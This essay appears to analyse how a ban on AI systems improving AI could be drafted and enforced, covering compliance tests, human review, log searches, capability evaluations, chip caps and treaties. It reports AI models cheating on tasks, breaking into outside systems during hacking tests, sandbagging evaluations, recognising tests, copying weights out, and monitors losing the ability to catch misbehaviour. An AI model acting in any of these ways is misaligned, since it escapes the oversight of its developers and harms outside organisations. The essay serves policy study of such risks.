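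Some agents run whole series of experiments alone. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that beat two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extends the idea to ten faults in small open-weight models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with five agents working on each. Each agent read the literature, picked a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted its score where the other agents could see it. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

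No company has reported an AI that designs and trains its successor unaided. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of such an AI by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but it would work under human supervision. The company said in September that it already had a research "intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

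### What the share of AI-written code measures

The best-known measure of how far a company has gone towards AI improving AI is the share of its new code that AI writes. Anthropic puts this at more than 80 per cent for code that enters its main codebase, and its leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experiments. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, had not written any code himself for over two months.

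AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code as of April 2026, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and engineers approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The other public numbers measure different things. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI had written 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some projects, and that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55 per cent of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year. EconoTimes describes a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

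A legislature could cap the share of code that AI writes, but that share doesn't measure what the code does. A company whose AI writes 90 per cent of its billing software and none of its training program is not improving AI with AI, and one with the opposite pattern could have a low overall share. Anthropic has since published a more relevant figure, saying in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is less than a third of the share for code, which suggests that writing code is the easiest part of the work to hand over. The effect of a legal limit on this measure would depend on how the company counted pieces of work and what it meant by leading one.

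### Five tests

A drafter has at least five other ways to separate forbidden work from ordinary work. A particular use of AI could be a breach if:

- a found system, A Narrow Path's term for one that training produced, has improved another found system, however indirectly;
- no person approved the particular change and helped to make it;
- the company would lose more output by giving it up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers;
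- it takes more than 10 per cent of the company's computing power;
- it has doubled the pace at which the company's models improve.

The 10 per cent and the doubling are examples, not anyone's proposal. Each judgement in the table applies to one activity by itself, as companies practised it in 2025 and 2026, except in the last row, which describes something nobody has yet done.

| Activity | Found system | Approval and assistance | Labour replaced | Computing power | Faster progress |
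|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion in a training program | Breach | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Agent writes training code and a person reviews it | Breach | No breach, if the review is real | Probably a breach | Unclear | Unclear |
| AlphaEvolve tunes chip code | Breach | No breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Model writes training data for another, or grades it | Breach | Unclear | No breach | Unclear | No breach |
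| Agents run experiments alone | Breach | Breach | Unclear | No breach | Unclear |
| AI designs its successor | Breach | Breach | Breach | Probably a breach | Probably a breach |

The found-system test forbids everything in the table, because a neural network did the improving each time. It would also cover more over time, since AI now writes most of the new code at Google and Anthropic, and before long almost every tool their researchers use will be partly the work of a found system. A drafter could avoid this by counting only direct changes to a model's weights, training data or grades. Code completion, reviewed training code and AlphaEvolve would then all be legal. This narrower rule would also permit a workaround that a literal reading of A Narrow Path allows, in which a model writes the program that does the improving. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule already works this way. It is readable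 code that no longer needs a model, and by May 2025 Google's data centres had been running it for more than a year.

A limit on computing power hardly affects agents that run experiments on their own, because their research is cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 at the rate Chen, Wen and Kirchner give, $4 an hour per agent. One chip each at $2 an hour adds at most $480, so work on one fault costs under $1,500, not counting scoring. The larger difficulty is deciding what to count. An agent that writes training code uses little computing power itself, but it may start experiments that use a lot. A company could have the agent prepare each experiment and a person start it, then record the chip use as human research.

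Chips can move easily between categories of work, as OpenAI's experience shows. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence of critical hacking ability. The following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, fell by 59.2 per cent. Chips for the same kind of work on other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. A cap on self-improvement like California's could similarly lead a company to move chips into work it describes differently.

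The speed test comes closest to measuring the danger, but it can be applied only after the fact. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls on the example threshold, and its range of uncertainty extends well to either side. A company near the threshold could dispute the benchmarks or attribute the gain to new chips. It could also divide the work into pieces that each comply. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent cut in training time is negligible, but 69 successive cuts of that size would halve the training time. The test therefore has to cover everything a company does with AI together, which means an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular job is legal.

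### The thresholds of Clymer and colleagues

The labour test comes from Clymer and colleagues, who published two thresholds in April 2025 after a two-day workshop of 20 experts. A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It has crossed the threshold if it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its internal software research and development than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Internal software research and development here includes running experiments, building infrastructure and security engineering.

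If agents let staff get M times as much done, a company that gave up the agents would lose 1 − 1/M of its output. If output falls in proportion to staff, laying off half the staff cuts it by 50 per cent, and the threshold, where the two losses are equal, is M = 2. Research output would probably fall by less, since the best projects would continue. If halving the staff cut output by 40 per cent, the threshold would be about M = 1.7.

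The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 poll corresponds to an M of about 4, or a loss of 75 per cent. Even if respondents exaggerated somewhat, the true M would have to be less than half that to fall below Threshold One, so Anthropic's research teams had probably crossed it by then.

No inspector could observe either loss, however, and a company could influence both. It could measure output by the progress of its models, which depends on chips as well as labour and so would fall less without agents than the amount of work done would. It could also hire many reviewers and require one to approve every change. Laying off half of them would then delay work across the company, so the company would be further from the threshold even though AI was doing more of the research.

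Threshold Two concerns agents that can dramatically accelerate the improvement of catastrophic capabilities. Its definition has four parts, and all of them must hold:

- **Rapid improvement:** AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within one year.
- **Catastrophic capabilities:** They can improve themselves or other AI systems enough to disrupt key government institutions or cause destruction on the scale of tens of millions of deaths, for example by developing new weapons of mass destruction.
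- **Little computing power:** They can do this with less than 100 times the computing power that developers at the frontier use for training at the time.
- **Little human assistance:** They need no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

The threshold allows more computing power than the word "little" suggests. An agent that needed fifty times as much as a frontier training run would still qualify, although almost nobody who stole it could supply that much. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold, since cheap and rapid improvement through software alone may not happen. They also propose no way to measure it, because a developer can see when progress has stopped but cannot be sure that a gentle upward trend will continue. A court applying the threshold would face the same uncertainty.

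They attach four safeguards to the thresholds. By the time AI crosses Threshold One, frontier developers should:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and assure their safety, even as AI automates this work;
- have robust tools for detecting internal agents that egregiously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs or researching weapons of mass destruction.

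By the time it crosses Threshold Two, they should:

- rapidly disclose to their home governments any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge or grow because of AI-accelerated research, including risks from agents they use only internally;
- have enough information security to stop people inside and outside the company, and AI systems, from stealing their critical AI software.

None of this forbids AI from improving AI. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are not binding, and are meant to help researchers and policymakers agree on what to prepare for. Clymer and colleagues thought most of the safety practices would take over two years to prepare, so a company that started when the paper came out would not finish most of them until after April 2027. One company has probably crossed Threshold One already.

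A legislature that turned Threshold One into a ban would go against its purpose. The legislature could more easily require the safeguards and tie them to indicators that Clymer and colleagues suggest developers track, such as how much code agents write and how long a task they can finish.

### What approval means at thousands of changes a day

The test of approval and assistance gives the most sensible results in the table. It permits code completion and AlphaEvolve and forbids an AI from designing its successor on its own. But its results depend on what a person does when approving something.

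Suppose a reviewer at an AI company has to approve 2,000 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day. She has about 14 seconds for each. At 15 minutes each, she would get through 32, and the company would need 63 reviewers.

In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. That is about 36 fixes per working day, which leaves 13 minutes to review each one if the engineer did nothing else. Reviewing that many fixes properly is just possible, and it gets harder as agents improve. Chen and Stratton found that review was a bottleneck at ordinary firms too. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

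Anthropic has responded by having another Claude review every proposed change before it joins the codebase. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. That is a good reason to use it, but the remaining human approval may amount to a person accepting what one AI wrote because another AI found no fault with it. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling justification for trusting them.

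A law could require a person to understand and sign each change. AI could then write no more code than people could read, which would slow companies greatly and might be what supporters of a ban want. A law that accepted approval of a whole project would slow them very little. If the law required approval only of each finished model, a person would decide once per generation, and AI could otherwise develop its successors without human approval.

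Stricter approval makes most sense for changes that could corrupt the next model without anyone noticing. Clymer and colleagues worry that misaligned agents could hide dangerous goals in training data, falsify safety experiments or, when grading other models, fail to report harmful behaviour. A rule could require a named person to approve any change to training data, graders, safety tests or monitoring software, and to explain it to inspectors on request. Other code could get lighter review. A company might still hide an important change in a routine one. Nobody can read millions of grades, so the approver would be approving the grader and a sample of its work.

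### Safety research that a plain ban would forbid

A plain ban on AI improving AI would have forbidden both 2026 projects in which Claude made other models safer, which would be a considerable loss. Across the ten faults, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. On deception they averaged 85 per cent, while methods from six experienced researchers averaged 20 per cent. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported an agent that reduced safety failures such as political bias with little human help.

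Twenty-eight safety researchers offered ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test of human guidance, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

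If a ban exempted safety research, the agents used for that research could also work on capability. Someone would only have to replace the tests for deception with tests of programming skill, and Anthropic has published the software for anyone to adapt. OpenAI cites this overlap in favour of automation, since an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. For a regulator, the overlap means that an exemption based on purpose would let a company keep its entire system for self-improvement running by calling the work safety research.

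The study's rules suggest conditions that would be easier to check. Its agents worked on models of roughly two to seven billion parameters, far below the frontier. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. A monitoring program compared the paper with the code and blocked any mismatch. The study also threw out methods that made a model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. An exemption would also need to exclude methods that made a model more capable.

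Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that faults like these are comparatively safe to hand over, because a benchmark measures whether a fix works, so a person cannot approve a bad one by mistake. That supports an exemption limited to faults that developers can measure, though the work would still need supervision. The monitor, which was the same model as the agents, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records (2.4 per cent). Anthropic also warns that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist, so this exemption would leave out some of the most important safety work.

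The exemption would not cover Claude Sonnet's work on Opus 4.8, because Opus is a large commercial model. A company could ask for permission case by case, as it could under Khanna's planned bill. That would delay useful fixes while people continued capability research, and this delay is the strongest reason to decide requests quickly. A company that had already tested a method on small models under the exemption would at least have evidence to support its request.

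### A rule for the leading company

In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a rule that avoids judging each activity. In a thread that Willison quotes, he said the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and that no company could build up a dangerous lead. Howard himself would rather spread self-improvement as widely as possible than slow it, but he thinks companies that say they favour a slowdown should be willing to follow this rule.

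The rule would restrain only one company at a time, the one best able to bear it. But the frontier could still advance. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 and company B's scores 95. B uses A's model to build one that scores 105. B is now the leader and has to stop using its new model for research, but A can use it to build one that scores 110. Each leader has to wait for a rival, which may slow progress, and the gap between companies stays small. The leader could also use its second-best model, which might be nearly as good, or keep its best one out of the rankings. Wide access would also give many more people the most capable research tool, making it harder to control.

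Howard's rule also needs a definition of "working on frontier AI", so it has the same problem. Anthropic tried to draw that line for its customers the same month. The documentation for Claude Fable 5 described hidden safeguards that would make the model less useful for frontier model development, such as building training pipelines or designing AI chips. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Researchers were outraged that they might get worse answers without being told, and Anthropic withdrew the policy.

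The estimate suggests that a rule based on the subject of a request could leave nearly all customers unaffected. It is much less informative about Anthropic's own research teams, whose daily work consists of such requests. For them, the rule would still have to distinguish an agent that fixes a slow data loader from one that designs the next model.

### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have faced this problem with other technologies. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines rules that rely on a proxy, a word or measure that stands in for the rule's goal. It starts with legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but whether a bicycle or a toy car counts is debatable. If the rule is meant to spare visitors from diesel fumes, it bans too much, because it also keeps out vehicles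 that don't burn diesel. If it is meant to stop loud music, it bans too little, because anyone can carry in a loudspeaker.

"AI improving AI" is a proxy for development that runs too fast, or with too little human understanding, for people to control. A ban that included code completion would prohibit something that doesn't pose this risk. A company could also cause the harm without breaking the ban, by buying ten times as many chips and having people design a dangerous model.

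Companies will also look for ways to follow a ban's wording while defeating its purpose. In 1992 the United States Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. A court later ruled that the law did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because it copied music from a computer. The court recognized that any recorder could escape the law in the same way if the music passed through a computer first. An AI company could similarly have a person click to approve an agent's improvement, which would satisfy the approval test, or pass the improvement through an ordinary program to escape the narrow version of the found-system test.

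Newsom's definition of recursive self-improvement covers only improvement "without human input", so a system that improves itself with a little human input would fall outside it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty left a similar gap. It banned countries from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", and the Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit.

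A rough proxy can still be useful. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police find it much easier to follow than an instruction to drive safely. The equivalent for AI might be a rule against letting an agent change a frontier model's training data, graders or safety tests without a named person's approval. It would miss some risky work and interrupt some harmless work, but an engineer would know when it applied. The article on misspecification recommends using as few proxies as possible, stating a rule's purpose in its text and reviewing the rule often, as California's bill would do with its cap.

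Broader wording does not solve the problem either. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay, proposes restricting systems that can change their own behaviour in response to results unless a person takes part in the training. Its author would include a moratorium on AI that improves itself or trains other AI, and guesses that this might make people 20 per cent safer. The author also lists ways round such rules, such as joining two permitted systems into a forbidden one, or giving a chatbot a memory so that it adapts although its weights never change.

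A commenter objected that the rule would cover ordinary factory control. Since the mid-1990s, manufacturers have used neural networks to estimate what is happening in a process and adjust it continuously. Self-driving cars and advanced heating systems also work by feedback. A literal ban on AI improving AI could likewise cover a factory controller that updates its own neural network. Limiting the ban to general-purpose models above a certain size would exclude such controllers.

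The commenter added that control engineers already limit how far and how fast these systems may adjust themselves. A rule for AI research could similarly let agents make changes within set bounds and require a person to approve any change beyond them. Whoever set the bounds would need to know how much each change could alter a model, which is much harder to calculate for a neural network than for an oven.

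## How a breach would be detected and a ban enforced

An inspector who arrives months after a suspected breach has to prove that it happened, and the proof required depends on whether the law forbids an act, a capability or a purpose. Suppose an engineer's coding agent made training eight per cent faster. If the law forbids the act, the inspector needs the company's record of code changes, which lists who or what made each change and when. If it forbids a capability, that record hardly matters, and the inspector has to test the agent. If it forbids a purpose, the inspector has to work out from plans, messages and testimony what the engineer and her managers were trying to do.

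| Trigger | What an inspector has to prove | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | An AI system improved another one, or copied itself | Logs of code changes, commands and chip use; incident reports | The company keeps the logs, and someone has to search them |
| Capability | A system could do AI research or copy itself unaided | Capability evaluations | A low score may only mean a poor test |
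| Purpose | Someone meant to create self-improving AI | Plans, budgets, messages, witnesses | Few people know, and they work for the company |

### Searching the logs

Logs are strong evidence because they record what a system did, so nobody has to get it to show an ability in a test. But a company can hold the record of a breach for months without noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, from hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three cases of Claude getting into other organisations' systems. The scan relied on an AI agent and missed some transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across these and found a fourth case, from January.

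Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, and no others that were as serious. Reading each flagged transcript for one minute would have taken a person about 77 working years, so regulators would also have to rely on AI to read logs. AI reviewers make mistakes, however. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated reviewer to look for cheating in its own test logs and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

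This kind of search suits a ban on copying better than a ban on self-improvement. A model that copies itself has to move a very large file to another machine, and a program can look for that. A change that improves a training program looks like any other code change, and a company where AI writes most of the code would have thousands of code changes. Logs could still help check the human approval condition. If a reviewer accepted a long change 14 seconds after it arrived, the log's timestamps would be good evidence that nobody had read it.

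Companies also try to catch forbidden acts as they happen. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. An alert from such a monitor could be the first sign that a ban on these acts has been breached. But the full study behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

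### The European duty to report

The European Union already requires companies to report autonomous replication in some circumstances. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure at which ControlAI would require a licence. The Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice that accompanies the Act also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out. A company that has signed the code must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in such a breach.

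The rule requires a company to tell the regulator when a model escapes, so the company would break it only by failing to report the escape. The reports would still provide evidence for enforcing a ban on autonomous replication, and concealment is often easier to prove than negligence.

But the five days start only when the company finds out. OpenAI did not suspect its own agents of the Hugging Face attack until nine days after it peaked. The item on weights covers only copies that leave a secure environment, so a model that secretly kept extra copies running on its developer's own servers might not trigger it. No equivalent item covers self-improvement, so a company could let its agents redesign its whole training process without having a reportable incident.

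### Why a test can miss a function

A capability evaluation can prove that a model has an ability, but a model's failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts to copy itself to a new machine. An inspector who gives it ten attempts has an 82 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while one who gives it 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

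Inspectors are also likely to be worse than the developer at getting a model to show an ability. The developer knows which instructions and tools suit its model and can run it for much longer. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that companies use 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as the public does. A ban also gives the developer a reason not to help, because a company that revealed a forbidden ability could lose the model.

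Another problem is that models may deliberately underperform on tests. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's findings by the law firm CMS, reports that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that there was not yet any evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. This is some reassurance about the models, but a developer could still supply the prompt. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. An inspector could guard against the simplest version by running the weights on a government machine without the company's instructions, but that would not help if the company had trained the model to fail.

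A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In one AISI alignment evaluation, which examines how a model chooses to behave, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this and still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure does not show that the results were wrong.

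*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 contained internal signs that treating the situation as a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The share for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or whether the changes made the model look safer or less safe.

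A model's suspicion that it is being tested does the most damage to tests of what it *would* do. A model that can do AI research may still show this ability in a test it recognises, unless it has a reason to hide it. ControlAI's safety case is more vulnerable because it relies on a model's behaviour in tests as evidence that the model will not use a dangerous ability. A regulator who accepted such arguments would also want records from ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

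### Witnesses and inspectors

A project's purpose is hard to infer from code or test scores, so a ban based on purpose depends heavily on whistleblowers. They can say what a project was for and tell an inspector which of several million log entries to read. But if automation lets five people and many AI agents do a project that used to need fifty engineers, only those five people can report it, and each is easier to identify. A ban that protected whistleblowers would therefore work best early, while many people still take part in the research.

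Inspectors inside the company could make up for some of this, and both Khanna's planned bill and California's would use outside auditors or evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest thing to a trial run. Brinsa reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. One of the most useful facts was the date each model became available to most of the company's staff. Outsiders cannot see that date, and California would need it to enforce its proposed waiting period.

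Publishing the evidence was harder. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence and redacted most of the important parts. METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR said readers still had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive.

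That is a fair reason to keep details from the public, but not from a regulator. Tax inspectors read company accounts that competitors never see. A statute could give inspectors all the details, let a court hear sensitive evidence in private and allow redactions only in the published version. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic now for the full METR report.

The case for outside checks is strong even with the redactions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence of the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. A regulator with only the February report might have accepted its conclusion. Preparing material for METR also led Anthropic to find the hacking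 incident that its own search had missed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have closer access, much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six of them have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, though Anthropic can still require redactions of some findings. Anthropic and other companies have also pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company that expected an inspector to find a breach could refuse to renew them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, added that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability would also matter in court, where a defendant's expert would want to repeat the measurement that proved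 the breach.

### Counting chips under a cap

Enforcing a cap like California's, on the share of computing power that goes to self-improvement, requires a clear definition of what counts as well as a way to measure use. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips and the cap is 10 per cent. It runs research agents on 10,000 chips (5 per cent), and those agents launch experiments on another 50,000 (25 per cent). The company complies only if the rule excludes the experiments.

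| What counts as self-improvement | Share of chips | Under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| The agents only | 5% | Complies |
| The agents and every experiment they launched | 5% + 25% = 30% | Breach |
| The agents and the experiments that no person signed off, if people signed off four-fifths of them | 5% + 5% = 10% | Exactly at the cap |

Counting only the agents would make the cap almost meaningless, because most of the computing power in AI research goes into experiments. The company could double its agents, let them fill half its chips with experiments and still comply. The sign-off rule looks better, but it gives the company a reason to have someone approve a list of experiments every morning without reviewing them. A safer rule would count any experiment that an agent designed or launched unless the company could show that a person had designed it.

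The rule also has to define the total from which the share is calculated. If half of the company's chips serve customers and the cap applies only to the rest, the same agents take up 10 per cent, and the agents and their experiments together take up 60 per cent. The averaging period matters too, because a company that devoted 30 per cent of its chips to self-improvement for ten days and none for the next twenty would average 10 per cent over the month. Rented chips would have to count, or the company could move its experiments to a cloud provider. Since a new chip can do several times as much work as an old one, the meter should count operations rather than chips.

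Companies probably have most of the data needed to detect a breach. Anthropic gave METR figures on its training compute in each area of research, and OpenAI could work out how many chips had moved away from its Astra model. But an inspector could not check how a company labels its computing jobs by watching the chips, because a research agent and a customer's chatbot are both finished models producing text and look much the same from outside. The inspector would need records of which account launched each job and for what purpose.

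### Progress that data-centre monitoring cannot see

All of this assumes that inspectors know which companies to visit. Advanced AI needs so many chips that a large project is hard to hide, but smaller sites are harder to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) compare sites of different sizes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that intelligence agencies could probably track down sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

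Better algorithms help small sites catch up. The draft uses an estimate that training a model to a given level takes a third as many operations each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two years and 10^22 in a little over six. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in one cabinet, could do 10^24 operations in two years and 10^22 in about a week.

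The trend might slow, especially if a ban kept AI systems from looking for better methods. But a breach can also happen on a small scale. The Anthropic agents that corrected faults in small models needed only one chip each. A hidden team could use similar agents to search for more efficient training methods, and no one watching power lines or satellite photographs would notice. Many of these discoveries might not work on larger models, which is the best reason to think that monitoring big data centres would still catch many breaches.

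### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues propose banning the research as well as the training. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Countries would register clusters larger than sixteen H100 chips, or their equivalent, and move them into declared facilities within 120 days.

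The restricted research would include better methods for building frontier models, ways of training models on scattered or consumer machines, and kinds of AI that do not rely on machine learning. An international office would decide which research could continue under supervision and which had to stop.

The draft gives three reasons. First, with the threefold yearly gain, regulators would eventually have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible. Second, a sudden advance could make the limits obsolete without warning. By one estimate, the transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Third, a different approach to AI might need far less computing power than today's.

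Their rule avoids the worst problem of a function ban because it applies whether a person or a machine did the research. An inspector would not have to determine whether an agent or an engineer had improved a training program, or whether the engineer's approval was real. But the rule is also far broader than a function ban. It would restrict the eight per cent speed-up even if the engineer had written every line by hand, because the speed-up makes frontier development more efficient.

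To find breaches, governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence, and protect and reward whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research, wherever it took place. This check could expose secret research because a discovery is of little use until someone trains a model with it, but it would work only on runs that inspectors can see.

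Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They expect their agreement to sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections. Tracking researchers could also help an authoritarian government. They argue that an uncontrolled race is worse for freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence is close. A government that doubts this would be accepting definite losses, possibly for decades, to prevent something it does not expect.

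The plan also relies on monitoring AI research, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. As agents learn to do the same work, people without those skills could contribute by renting or downloading a model. The draft, which appeared in November 2025, focuses on preventing training, but it warns that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control the running of models, through more invasive measures. Anthropic's agents have since outperformed human researchers on some well-defined problems, so it may already be too late to rely on controlling training alone.

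### Other countries

A national ban would catch companies that the country's inspectors can reach. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. A company could also move its research staff or AI agents to a country without a ban, and its home regulator would then have to rely on foreign authorities for the logs.

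The proposed agreement would start with the usual pressure on countries that stayed out or cheated, such as export controls on chips, visa bans and sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project. Weapons treaties offer precedents for inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of certain missile factories around the clock and weigh vehicles as they left.

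Code has no gate of that kind, so the closer precedent for a function ban may be the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries could not reliably detect them. Governments that could count chips but not read one another's code might likewise agree to limit large training runs first and leave the use of AI to improve AI to national law. Each government would then have to trust the others' inspectors to police the function it feared most, unless the treaty also let foreign inspectors into the companies.

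### Models that are already public

Once a model's weights are on the internet, nobody can recall them. A country could order websites to take the files down and require cloud companies to refuse to run them, but people who already have copies could keep using them on their own machines. An act ban would make it illegal to use such a model to improve another, and an ability ban might make it illegal to have the model at all. Neither ban could be enforced against someone who has a few chips and doesn't need a cloud provider.

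The draft agreement's registration rule begins at about sixteen H100s, roughly what one copy of a model with a trillion weights needs. Smaller models, including the 27-billion-parameter one that spread across four countries, would run well below that threshold. Scher and colleagues chose the number to spare hobbyists and because smaller clusters are so hard to find, but they say it might have to fall to eight.

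The models with public weights in late 2026 are weaker at AI research than the best closed models, so people running them in secret are not yet the main danger. Any new release could change that. A ban would therefore have to prohibit publishing the weights of any model that fails the capability test, and inspectors would have to run the test before publication, while the developer still has the only copy.
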